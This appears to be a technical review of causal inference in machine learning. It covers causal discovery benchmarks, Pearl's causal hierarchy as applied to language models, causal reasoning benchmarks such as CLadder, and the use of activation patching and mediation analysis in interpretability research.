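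Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, used a much wider range of simulations, including 100 models of everyday operations and 100 built around scientific formulas. They scored 18 methods by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1. These are some of the results without interventions:

| Method | Random models | Everyday operations | Scientific formulas |
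|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained neural network) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GIES (stepwise graph search) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

NOTEARS graphs needed an average of 59 corrections each, compared with 140 for the random order, probably because NOTEARS outputs fewer arrows. PC took only about 20 seconds per graph on average, which fits a 2013 claim that software can infer causes in seconds, but most of its graphs were poor.

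FoundCause was trained on many simulated models before the test, so some of its lead may come from training on data similar to the test data. On 13 real datasets its average score fell to 0.21, and the best method reached only 0.39. The "true" graphs for those datasets come partly from expert opinion, so some of the apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes.

### Tests on real interventions

Biologists can turn down one gene at a time and measure how active the others are in each cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used data from two such experiments, each with about 163,000 cells, with interventions on 622 genes in one and 383 in the other.

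Nobody knows the full graph of influences between genes, so the benchmark uses two main scores. The first measures how much turning down gene A shifts the activity of gene B, averaged over all the arrows A → B that a method proposes. The second measures how often intervening on one gene significantly affects another when the proposed graph has no path between them.

Methods that learned from the interventions did no better overall than methods that ignored them. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from the others with decision trees and uses no causal theory, ranked first on one cell type and second on the other. Sortnregress, which Reisach and colleagues wrote to expose bad benchmarks, ranked third and first. PC ranked eighth and fifth. One causal method, DCDI-G, ranked second and third, but it missed many interactions.

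Chevalley and colleagues' experiment was not an ideal test of the theory. Most of these methods assume there are no causal loops, but genes influence one another in loops. Many of the programs were also too slow for the full set of genes, so the researchers ran them on smaller groups, which can leave out a gene that affects several others. But a biologist using these methods would face the same difficulties.

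Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, examined when causal methods start to fail. In clean simulations of ten genes, the causal methods AVICI and DCDI scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a measure similar to F1. Mean Difference, a method that uses the same calculation as an A/B test, scored 0.80. It subtracts gene B's average activity in untouched cells from its average in cells where gene A was switched down. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference came out ahead.

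Mean Difference also tended to score highest on real melanoma cells. It has an advantage there, because the real-data scores are higher for large shifts after an intervention, and Mean Difference ranks gene pairs by the size of that shift. This advantage can't explain its lead in the noisy simulations, where Sprengel and Velten knew the true graph. The causal methods also disagreed with one another. Among those that could handle all 221 genes, no two shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

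Data from more interventions might help methods learn causal graphs. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a neural network that predicts the results of gene interventions nobody has run. When its predictions were added to the data, leading CausalBench methods missed fewer effects.

Business data are even harder to learn from, because companies seldom act as often or as cleanly as laboratories do. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) recorded 71 kinds of corporate action and 11 accounting items for 2,901 American firms over 31 quarters. They asked three annotators which actions directly affect which items.

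For each action, the team measured how often a method ranked an affected item above an unaffected one, so guessing would score 0.5. Discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, even with settings the team had chosen using the answers. A simple correlation over time scored 0.824. Ranking each item by how often the annotators had marked it as affected by *other* actions scored 0.860 without using the firms' data. When the team removed this advantage by comparing actions for the same item, correlation fell to 0.643 and the best discovery method to 0.579.

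Most actions were rare, which was part of the trouble. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation required about 752 occurrences, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer, a shortage that no algorithm can overcome. The labels are also debatable, since all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 pairs marked as direct effects.

### Why few people use causal methods

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, blame the low adoption of causal machine learning partly on unconvincing tests. They discuss methods for estimating effects as well as methods for learning graphs, and their main example concerns effects. IHDP, a popular benchmark, combines real data about infants with simulated outcomes. The program RealCause learns from a dataset like this and generates new ones with known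 effects for testing methods.

RealCause's original test gave an error of 0.17 on a version of IHDP whose true effect was 4.02. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced this, then changed only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. Over 20 seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. When they kept one seed and tried 100 versions of IHDP, each with its own simulated outcomes and true effect, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. For one version with a true effect of −0.604, the average error over 20 seeds was 6.2. The ranking of the methods being tested also changed, so the method a researcher judged best could depend on chance.

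They still defend synthetic data, because no real dataset contains both of a person's potential outcomes. In one experiment, they trained a neural method for counterfactuals on data that two different SCMs could have produced, so the right answer was not identifiable. The method repeatedly settled on the same SCM, so its errors would all go in one direction. They want researchers to explain how they generate their data, test methods on cases that violate the methods' assumptions, and share standard tests.

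Loftus (2024), who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, blames the critics more than the tests in *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*. She argues that reviewers attack the assumptions of causal models because they are visible, while researchers who publish predictive models avoid this criticism by leaving readers to draw the causal conclusion. In one review of 1,170 health articles that Loftus cites, few studies were presented as estimating causal effects, but about 60% of the discussion sections included a recommended action. Loftus thinks we should judge a causal model by whether it is useful for a particular purpose, even if parts of it are wrong.

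Loftus also suspects that computer scientists are biased against causal methods. Loftus thinks they like algorithms that run automatically on any data and reward whoever wins prediction contests, whereas building a causal model takes someone who understands the problem. Loftus admits having no evidence for this part of the argument.

It fits causal discovery poorly. The field had its own contests, and CausalBench scored methods against the effects of real interventions, yet simple methods often did best. Better tests would not obviously increase adoption, since the most careful ones so far have mostly given practitioners reasons to avoid causal discovery. Loftus's standard of usefulness is more promising. Amazon's engineers got good diagnoses of network faults from a graph they knew was partly wrong.

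### Causes hidden in pixels

All these methods start with a list of meaningful variables, which raw pixels don't provide. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set the goal of discovering high-level causal variables from low-level data such as pixels. A robot might learn from video that a scene contains a cup and a table, and that pushing the table moves the cup. Schölkopf and colleagues hoped that a system with a causal model of this kind could adapt to a new setting by relearning only the parts that had changed.

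Many sets of hidden variables can explain the same images. If two hidden variables are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, for example, their sum and difference are also independent and Gaussian, and describe the images just as well. Researchers therefore need more information, such as interventions, several views of the same scene, or changes over time. They have proved many theorems about when such information is enough.

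In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a box containing a coloured light, two rotating polarizers, a camera and some sensors. They set the light's three colour levels and the polarizers' two angles themselves, so they knew the true values the methods were meant to recover.

None of the three methods consistently recovered the five settings. One received 60,000 photographs, including some taken under interventions on each setting, and its recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true ones. On simulated photographs without noise, the correlation was 0.891. Another method couldn't separate the two angles, although its data included readings from a sensor that tracked one of them almost perfectly. An ordinary neural network trained on labelled examples could predict all five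 settings, so the photographs did contain enough information to recover them.

The theorems of causal representation learning are about structural causal models and interventions, so the research qualifies for the "machinery" grade. No well-known product openly relies on it, although a company could be using it privately. Gamella and colleagues struggled even to find methods with public, tested code.

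## 2018 to 2026: language models and the claim that prediction cannot yield causal reasoning

Much of the work on causal discovery rests on the belief that intelligent machines need a causal model. Pearl (2018) stated the strongest form of this belief in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arguing that no system can reach human-level intelligence by learning from data alone. Language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text, soon became a test of this argument.

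### Pearl's argument

The argument runs in five steps:

1. Nearly all learning machines adjust their parameters to fit observed data, so they learn associations.
2. Information from one of the three levels cannot answer questions from a higher one. Passive observations, however many, can't tell us what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.
3. A cleverer training goal doesn't help. Pearl wrote that "the nature of our objective function does not matter" as long as the system optimizes some property of the observed data.
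4. Human-level intelligence includes answering questions about untried actions and about what would have happened otherwise.
5. A machine therefore needs a causal model as well as data.

Step 2 is mathematics. The other steps are claims about machines, their data and the nature of intelligence, which no theorem can settle.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In 2020, Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of step 2, which they call the causal hierarchy theorem. In their terms, the level of intervention collapses to the level of association for a given SCM if every other SCM that produces the same observational data also implies the same results for interventions. They prove that this never happens. Counterfactuals can collapse to interventions, for example when one variable copies another, but the probability of drawing such an SCM at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

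One of their examples has a drug that half of patients take and an illness from which half recover, with no correlation between the two. The drug may simply do nothing. But the same records would also appear if there were four equally common kinds of patient:

| Takes the drug | Recovers | Would recover with the drug | Would recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
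| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this example, giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The benefit does not appear in the records because the only patients who would gain from the drug never take it.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. The theorem applies to someone who has lower-level data and no assumptions. With a causal graph, the same data are often sufficient, as in the kidney-stone example.

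The theorem also concerns the variables that the data record, which matters more for language models. The variables in hospital records are the drug and the recovery, but in text they are words. If a sentence reports that a drug raised recovery from 50% to 75% in a randomized trial, a program that predicts text can learn the result of that intervention by passive observation. The theorem does not stop the program from learning what the drug does in this way, but it still limits what the program can learn about interventions on the text itself, such as how an author would have continued if someone had changed a word.

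### Causal knowledge in text

ChatGPT surprised some causality researchers. On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast with Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma, who developed DoWhy, one of the two recalls expecting ChatGPT to fail because he thought causality requires interventional data. He asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it answered correctly. Thinking that this fact was too common, he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and ChatGPT got that right too.

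Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl about the same systems. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contained causal information. He agreed that the restrictions between levels no longer held for such data. He had tested ChatGPT with a question about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at a captain's signal, asking whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first explained that shooting people is dangerous, but after several prompts it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+.

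This was a large concession, since it gave up step 1 for the most important learning systems of the period. Pearl's one reservation was that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on another problem with the same structure. In *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he calls the output of language models a "salad of rumors". By January 2026, in Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he was again arguing that more data and computing power could not overcome the limits set by the three levels. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Mackenzie, unless he meant only data that contain no causal information.

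Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, developed Pearl's reservation into the conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text already contained the relevant causal fact, and the model repeats it. They describe such text with a "meta SCM", whose variables encode facts about another SCM. If the other SCM has an arrow from smoking to cancer, a variable in the meta SCM might record whether a text states that smoking causes cancer, and a program can learn how that statement correlates with other words.

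Reciting known causal facts is enough for many purposes. Most people also learned from reading that smoking causes cancer. The objection that language models only recite such facts matters for problems whose answers nobody has written down, so the useful evidence comes from tests on new problems.

### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied directly to Pearl's 2018 argument. They pointed out that an experiment's results are still interventional data when somebody reads about them. A system might therefore learn from passive data how to experiment, and then discover new causes for itself. Similarly, someone who has watched electricians flip one switch after another can use the same method to find the kitchen switch in an unfamiliar house.

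In their main experiment, a neural network learned to imitate an expert in small simulated worlds with five variables, A to E. In each world, the expert first set every variable in turn and watched what changed. A cue then named one variable, and the expert chose the intervention that would raise it most. During training, the network only saw recordings of the expert and never acted itself.

In all the training worlds, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where E depended mainly on D, and it still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following the correlations. In another version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any one world, the network learned to experiment on just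 those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to change objects and use the results to work out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could then identify the third feature when it was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

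These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the network had to intervene in each new world rather than only watch the variables. But the results undermine the forecast that passive training rules out causal reasoning. They are also evidence against the strong form of the parrot hypothesis, because no recording contained the link from D to E. The worlds were tiny and had no causal loops, so the experiments show that such learning is possible but not how far it extends.

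### Corr2Cause

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two benchmarks that test language models on formal causal problems. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), one of them, Corr2Cause, is meant to test pure causal reasoning, separate from knowledge of the world. Its more than 200,000 questions use abstract variables. For example, given that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, a model might have to decide whether A directly causes C. The answer is yes if A directly causes C in every causal graph that fits the stated independences. Here only A → C ← B fits, so A does directly cause C.

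Most of the proposed causal claims in Corr2Cause are false, so a model that always answers no gets high accuracy. Researchers therefore report F1 scores, given here out of 100. Random guessing scores about 20, and GPT-4 scored 29. RoBERTa, an older model, scored 95 after fine-tuning on Corr2Cause questions, but its score fell to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two early-2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering. With a prompt that listed the steps of the PC algorithm, DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66. When the researchers gave each stage of PC its own prompt and passed its results to the next, the scores rose to 80 and 84.

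This is a real use of causal theory as machinery, in which a language model runs the PC algorithm. But an ordinary program could run PC on the stated independences and get every answer right. The scores measure how reliably a model can follow, in words, a long procedure that the researchers supplied.

### CLadder

The CLadder benchmark, released in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph, some probabilities and a type of question, calculates the answer with Pearl's formulas, and writes the problem as a short story with a yes-or-no question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that tests like this measure only whether a model can carry out an inference when it is given the necessary information. An analyst at a company would first have to work out the causal graph.

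In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and used them to test models released over several years. They also trained a random forest, which does no causal reasoning, on superficial features such as question length, certain words, and which of the first two numbers was larger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50.

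| | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Collider questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4 | 70.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 |

The forest's overall score is a serious problem for the benchmark. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the story. In collider questions, which ask about two independent causes of a common effect, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not". Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 16,000 CLadder examples, and all scored above 94% afterward. Because copies of the questions are widespread online, Clarke and colleagues think the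 leading models probably learned these patterns too.

Several experiments support this. Deleting the description of the graph and the background reduced five leading models' accuracy by at most 4.2 points. When probabilities needed for the calculation were deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it almost always got the question wrong once "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

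The brittleness is striking, but the deletions are weaker evidence. If a treatment has no confounders, comparing the two probabilities is the correct causal method, and a student without the graph would sensibly do the same. A student could also answer a collider question without any numbers, because neither cause affects the other.

The scores by question type also fit the shortcut theory poorly. The collider pattern is the easiest in the benchmark, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got three in ten of those questions wrong even with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the forest did no better than guessing, both reasoning models in the table scored over 93%. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points overall from reasoning, although it could have used any memorized patterns without reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the newest models use some shortcuts and also carry out many of the calculations.

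Clarke and colleagues' last test seems to contradict this. Every GPT model scored between 48% and 53% on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions, when asked for a one-word answer. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%, so CounterBench also has superficial patterns. The GPT scores stayed at chance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, with or without reasoning, which may reflect a problem with the questions or the prompt as much as a limit on the models.

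### What the training recipes contain

The published training recipes for these models don't include a causal graph or a step that checks whether an effect is identifiable. If Pearl's fifth step were right, the developers would have had to add a causal model somewhere. Meta's 2024 account of Llama 3 describes predicting about 15 trillion tokens of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and further training on which of two answers people preferred. DeepSeek-V3 went through similar pretraining and fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1 got most of its reasoning skill from reinforcement learning. Developers could still have added a causal step without publishing it. Fine-tuning on questions generated from SCMs would be an easy way for a company to use the theory, and Clarke and colleagues cite one research project that reported large gains from doing so.

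Reinforcement learning weakens the ceiling argument in a different way. The leading models are now trained on the results of their own actions, which are interventions, as well as on prediction. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths", because a machine that has tried two actions still can't infer the effect of a third, or of the first two combined, without a causal model. But reinforcement learning methods came from control theory and psychology, and drew little on SCMs.

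### When a model's own actions mislead it

Causal theory helped explain a problem with using predictive models as agents. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary restaurant chatbot that tells a customer the menu is cheeseburgers. The customer replies that it is tacos, but the chatbot soon says cheeseburgers again because it treats its own earlier words as evidence about the menu.

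Their minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. In the recordings, the choice of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

Now the model chooses for itself, without knowing θ. It picks box 1 at random, conditions on that choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. It will find a frog half the time. The prize's location is a confounder, since it affects both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. When the model makes the choice, the arrow from θ to a no longer exists, so the right calculation uses the do-operator:

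P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

Back-door adjustment then gives the chance of a prize as 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. In longer interactions, the model should treat all its own actions as interventions and everything it received from its environment as observations.

The example also explains why Lampinen and colleagues' network succeeded. Imitation is risky when the expert acts on information that the imitator can't see, but their expert started in each world with no more information than the network and had to experiment.

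Ortega and colleagues used one of Pearl's formulas in their research, but its effect on practice is harder to find. They point out that reinforcement learning and control theory already give the correct answer, because both treat an action as something the agent sets and never as a random variable that carries evidence. The rule they derive for choosing actions is to draw a guess about θ and act as the expert would if that guess were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The do-operator explained why existing methods worked and why naive imitation could fail.

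### Agents that adapt must have learned causes

In his 2018 paper, Pearl also made the narrower claim that no system can cope with changed environments without a causal model. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Richens had earlier led the work on counterfactual diagnosis at Babylon.

Their theorem concerns an agent that is told how its environment has changed and then makes a decision. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose the agent has zero regret under a large family of changes, which includes interventions that set any variable and random mixtures of those interventions. Then, for almost all decision problems of the type they study, someone who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the whole causal graph, and its probabilities, for every variable that affects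 the reward. If the regret is small but above zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding where the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet, and turning on the sprinkler wets it 80% of the time. We tell the agent that someone turned on the sprinkler with probability p and otherwise covered the lawn to keep it dry. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.8p, so a perfect agent switches its bet to "wet" when 0.8p passes 0.5, which happens at p = 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, which is P(wet | do(sprinkler on)). Repeating this with other interventions reveals the other probabilities and the arrows in the causal graph.

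The theorem's strength is that it makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained. For the same reason, it shows only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal graph, not that the network stores one. It also requires the agent to perform well under every intervention on every relevant variable, and no real system is known to do this. The proof covers only decisions that don't change the environment in ways that affect the reward, although Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be dropped. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps.

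### Description and recipe

Richens and Everitt show that Pearl was partly right. Causal knowledge is necessary for a strong kind of robustness, and SCMs can precisely describe what a robust agent knows. Their theorem does not support the further claim that engineers must build the causal model into the agent. An agent could acquire it from text, reinforcement learning or any other source with enough information. Wu and Yu reach a similar conclusion from philosophy in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*. They argue that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that his theory of causation remains valuable, and they still see a use for giving agents a causal inference engine.

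The theorem's practical implications are mostly limits on what training can guarantee. No training method can guarantee that a classifier will adapt to any change in its features or labels unless the training data contain enough information to show whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Without that information, a developer who wants the guarantee needs different data or extra assumptions. Richens and Everitt add that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn causes but does not ensure that it can.

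They also turned their proof into a method for discovering causes from an agent's decisions. In 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, the recovered graphs became more accurate as the agent's regret fell. A company could in principle use this method to find out what a capable system had learned about the company's market or patients. The company would first need a system that makes nearly optimal decisions under a long list of known interventions, and a way to check that the system does so.

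## 2020 to 2026: interventions inside neural networks

Richens and Everitt study an agent from the outside, through its decisions. Researchers who have a copy of a neural network can also change a number partway through its calculation and see how the answer changes. Since 2020 this has become one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, and many researchers who use it describe it in Pearl's terms.

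### A system with nothing hidden

Trained networks don't have the hidden confounders and missing counterfactuals that usually hinder causal inference. A network's code contains every equation, and therefore the whole causal graph. Researchers can record any internal value, set it to anything they like, and rerun the same input as often as they want. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems".

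A trained network is in effect a structural causal model whose equations are already known, so identification is trivial. Researchers don't need the do-calculus to learn what happens under do(z), because they can set z and run the network. Computing a counterfactual takes only a second run.

A language model performs billions of operations, few of which a person can interpret, so it is hard to tell which parts matter for a particular behaviour. To find out, researchers turned to mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the paths through which a cause acts.

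### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which also affects their disease. Aspirin is the mediator, as choice of department was at Berkeley. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome with treatment x and mediator level z, and let Z(x) be the level that the mediator reaches under x. If x is taking the drug and x* is not taking it, then

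- total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

When a drug changes how much aspirin a patient takes, the indirect effect is the difference in her outcome, without the drug, between taking her usual amount of aspirin and taking the amount she would have taken on the drug. An ordinary trial can't measure this, because finding out the second amount requires giving her the drug. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that if the treatment and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomizes both can't separate the direct and indirect effects. Pearl later found conditions under which a causal graph makes them identifiable. He also pointed out that the do-operator alone can't express some of these questions, because they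 involve disabling a path without fixing any variable.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

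### Activation patching

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt corresponded to the patient, a change in its wording to the treatment, and a part of the network to the mediator.

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". If that raised the ratio to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be a 100% increase. Nobody can run this kind of trial on patients, but it takes a fraction of a second on a network.

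The general procedure is now called activation patching, after the "activations" that a network's components output. An invented example shows the steps:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Colosseum is in the city of" and record every activation. The probability of "Rome" is 70%.
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it "The Parthenon is in the city of". The probability of "Rome" is 10%.
3. **Patched run.** Run the Parthenon prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from the clean run. The probability of "Rome" is now 40%.
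4. **Comparison.** The component's indirect effect is 40 − 10 = 30 points, out of a total effect of 60.

Researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component and rank the results.

Vig and colleagues found that gender bias passed through a small part of the network. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads, which move information between words, had as much effect as patching them all. By contrast, the effects of patching that model's neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, while patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3, so each neuron's effect depended heavily on the others.

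### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used patching to find where a model stores facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

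They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same position, the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately, recovered up to 6.6 points, and the attention blocks up to 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts, and they tested this by editing individual facts in those blocks. Their editing method, ROME, treats a block's weights W as a lookup table in which a vector k represents the subject and a vector v represents what the model retrieves about it. ROME finds new weights Ŵ that satisfy Ŵk = v while changing the other entries as little as possible. One such edit made the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

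Meng and colleagues draw explicitly on causal theory. They describe a neural network's states as a causal graph, cite Pearl's 2001 paper and Vig's, and calculate the indirect effect that those papers define.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues asked whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it first stores x + y at some location L, then adds z. We can run it on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeat the first run with the contents of L copied from the second. If we are right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

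This copying is called an interchange intervention. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test locates z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler causal model whose interventions correspond to interventions on the network. Probing, an older technique, trains a separate classifier to read information from the network's activations. Because a probe measures only association, it might detect z at L even if the network never uses z there.

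In their main experiment, they tested two networks on whether one sentence followed from another. A version of BERT, a language model from Google, scored 88% on a hard test, and an older type of network scored 46%. Using interchange interventions, they found evidence that BERT had partly learned the logical structure that generated the correct answers, but they found no such structure in the other network.

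The definition of abstraction comes from theoretical work on structural causal models. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned the test into a method for training a network to behave like a chosen causal model under interchange interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extended the definitions to concepts spread across many neurons. This research counts as machinery because the researchers run tests that the formal theory defines.

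### Other routes to patching

Researchers were changing activations inside neural networks before anyone called it mediation analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 2017 to 2019 in which researchers forced neurons on or off in image generators and translation systems. It credits Vig's team with popularizing the approach in 2020.

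The best-known study of "circuits", the small groups of components that carry out one task, was published by Kevin Wang and colleagues in late 2022, after the papers by Vig, Geiger and Meng. Its date therefore doesn't support a claim that circuit researchers discovered patching independently. They could have done so, because disabling a part to see what breaks is an obvious way to study any machine.

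This report therefore grades activation patching as "concept". Somebody would almost certainly have swapped activations between prompts without Pearl's work, but mediation analysis gave researchers a definition of the quantity they were estimating and a literature on how it can mislead.

Researchers in this field sometimes credit causal inference carelessly. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a Google DeepMind study, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) say that causal inference had developed the idea behind patching "under the name of do-calculus". They then describe forcing a node to take a different value, which is the do-operator, and use none of the calculus's three rules. Anyone who counted citations of Pearl's papers on the do-calculus would therefore wrongly record the study as a use of the calculus. The study did advance the scale of patching by applying it to Chinchilla,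 a model with 70 billion parameters, and found 45 components that supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

### The interaction term

Patching a clean value into a corrupted run is called denoising. Many researchers do the reverse, called noising, and patch a corrupted value into a clean run. Suppose putting the component's Parthenon value into the Colosseum run lowers the probability of "Rome" from 70% to 65%. The component's effect measured by noising is then 5 points, compared with 30 by denoising.

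Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the gap using mediation theory. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one, M the component, and Y the output:

- PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which denoising measures
- NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which noising measures
- INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Adding the first and third lines gives NIE = PIE + INT. In the example, INT is 70 − 40 − 65 + 10 = −25, so NIE is 30 − 25 = 5.

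PIE stands for pure indirect effect, the effect that passes through the component alone. INT is an interaction, the amount by which the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" (NIE) to mean the PIE, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in which the NIE also includes the interaction. Noising, which had become the default, mixes the PIE and INT under either convention.

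The sign of the interaction depends on how components combine. Suppose two components each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and we patch one of them:

| How the network combines them | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs either one | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Needs both | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Language models make interaction hard to avoid. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so information can always go around any one component, and the later layers combine everything nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

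INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average curvature of the rest of the computation. If the prompts are nearly the same, or the later layers are nearly linear over the relevant range, the interaction is small.

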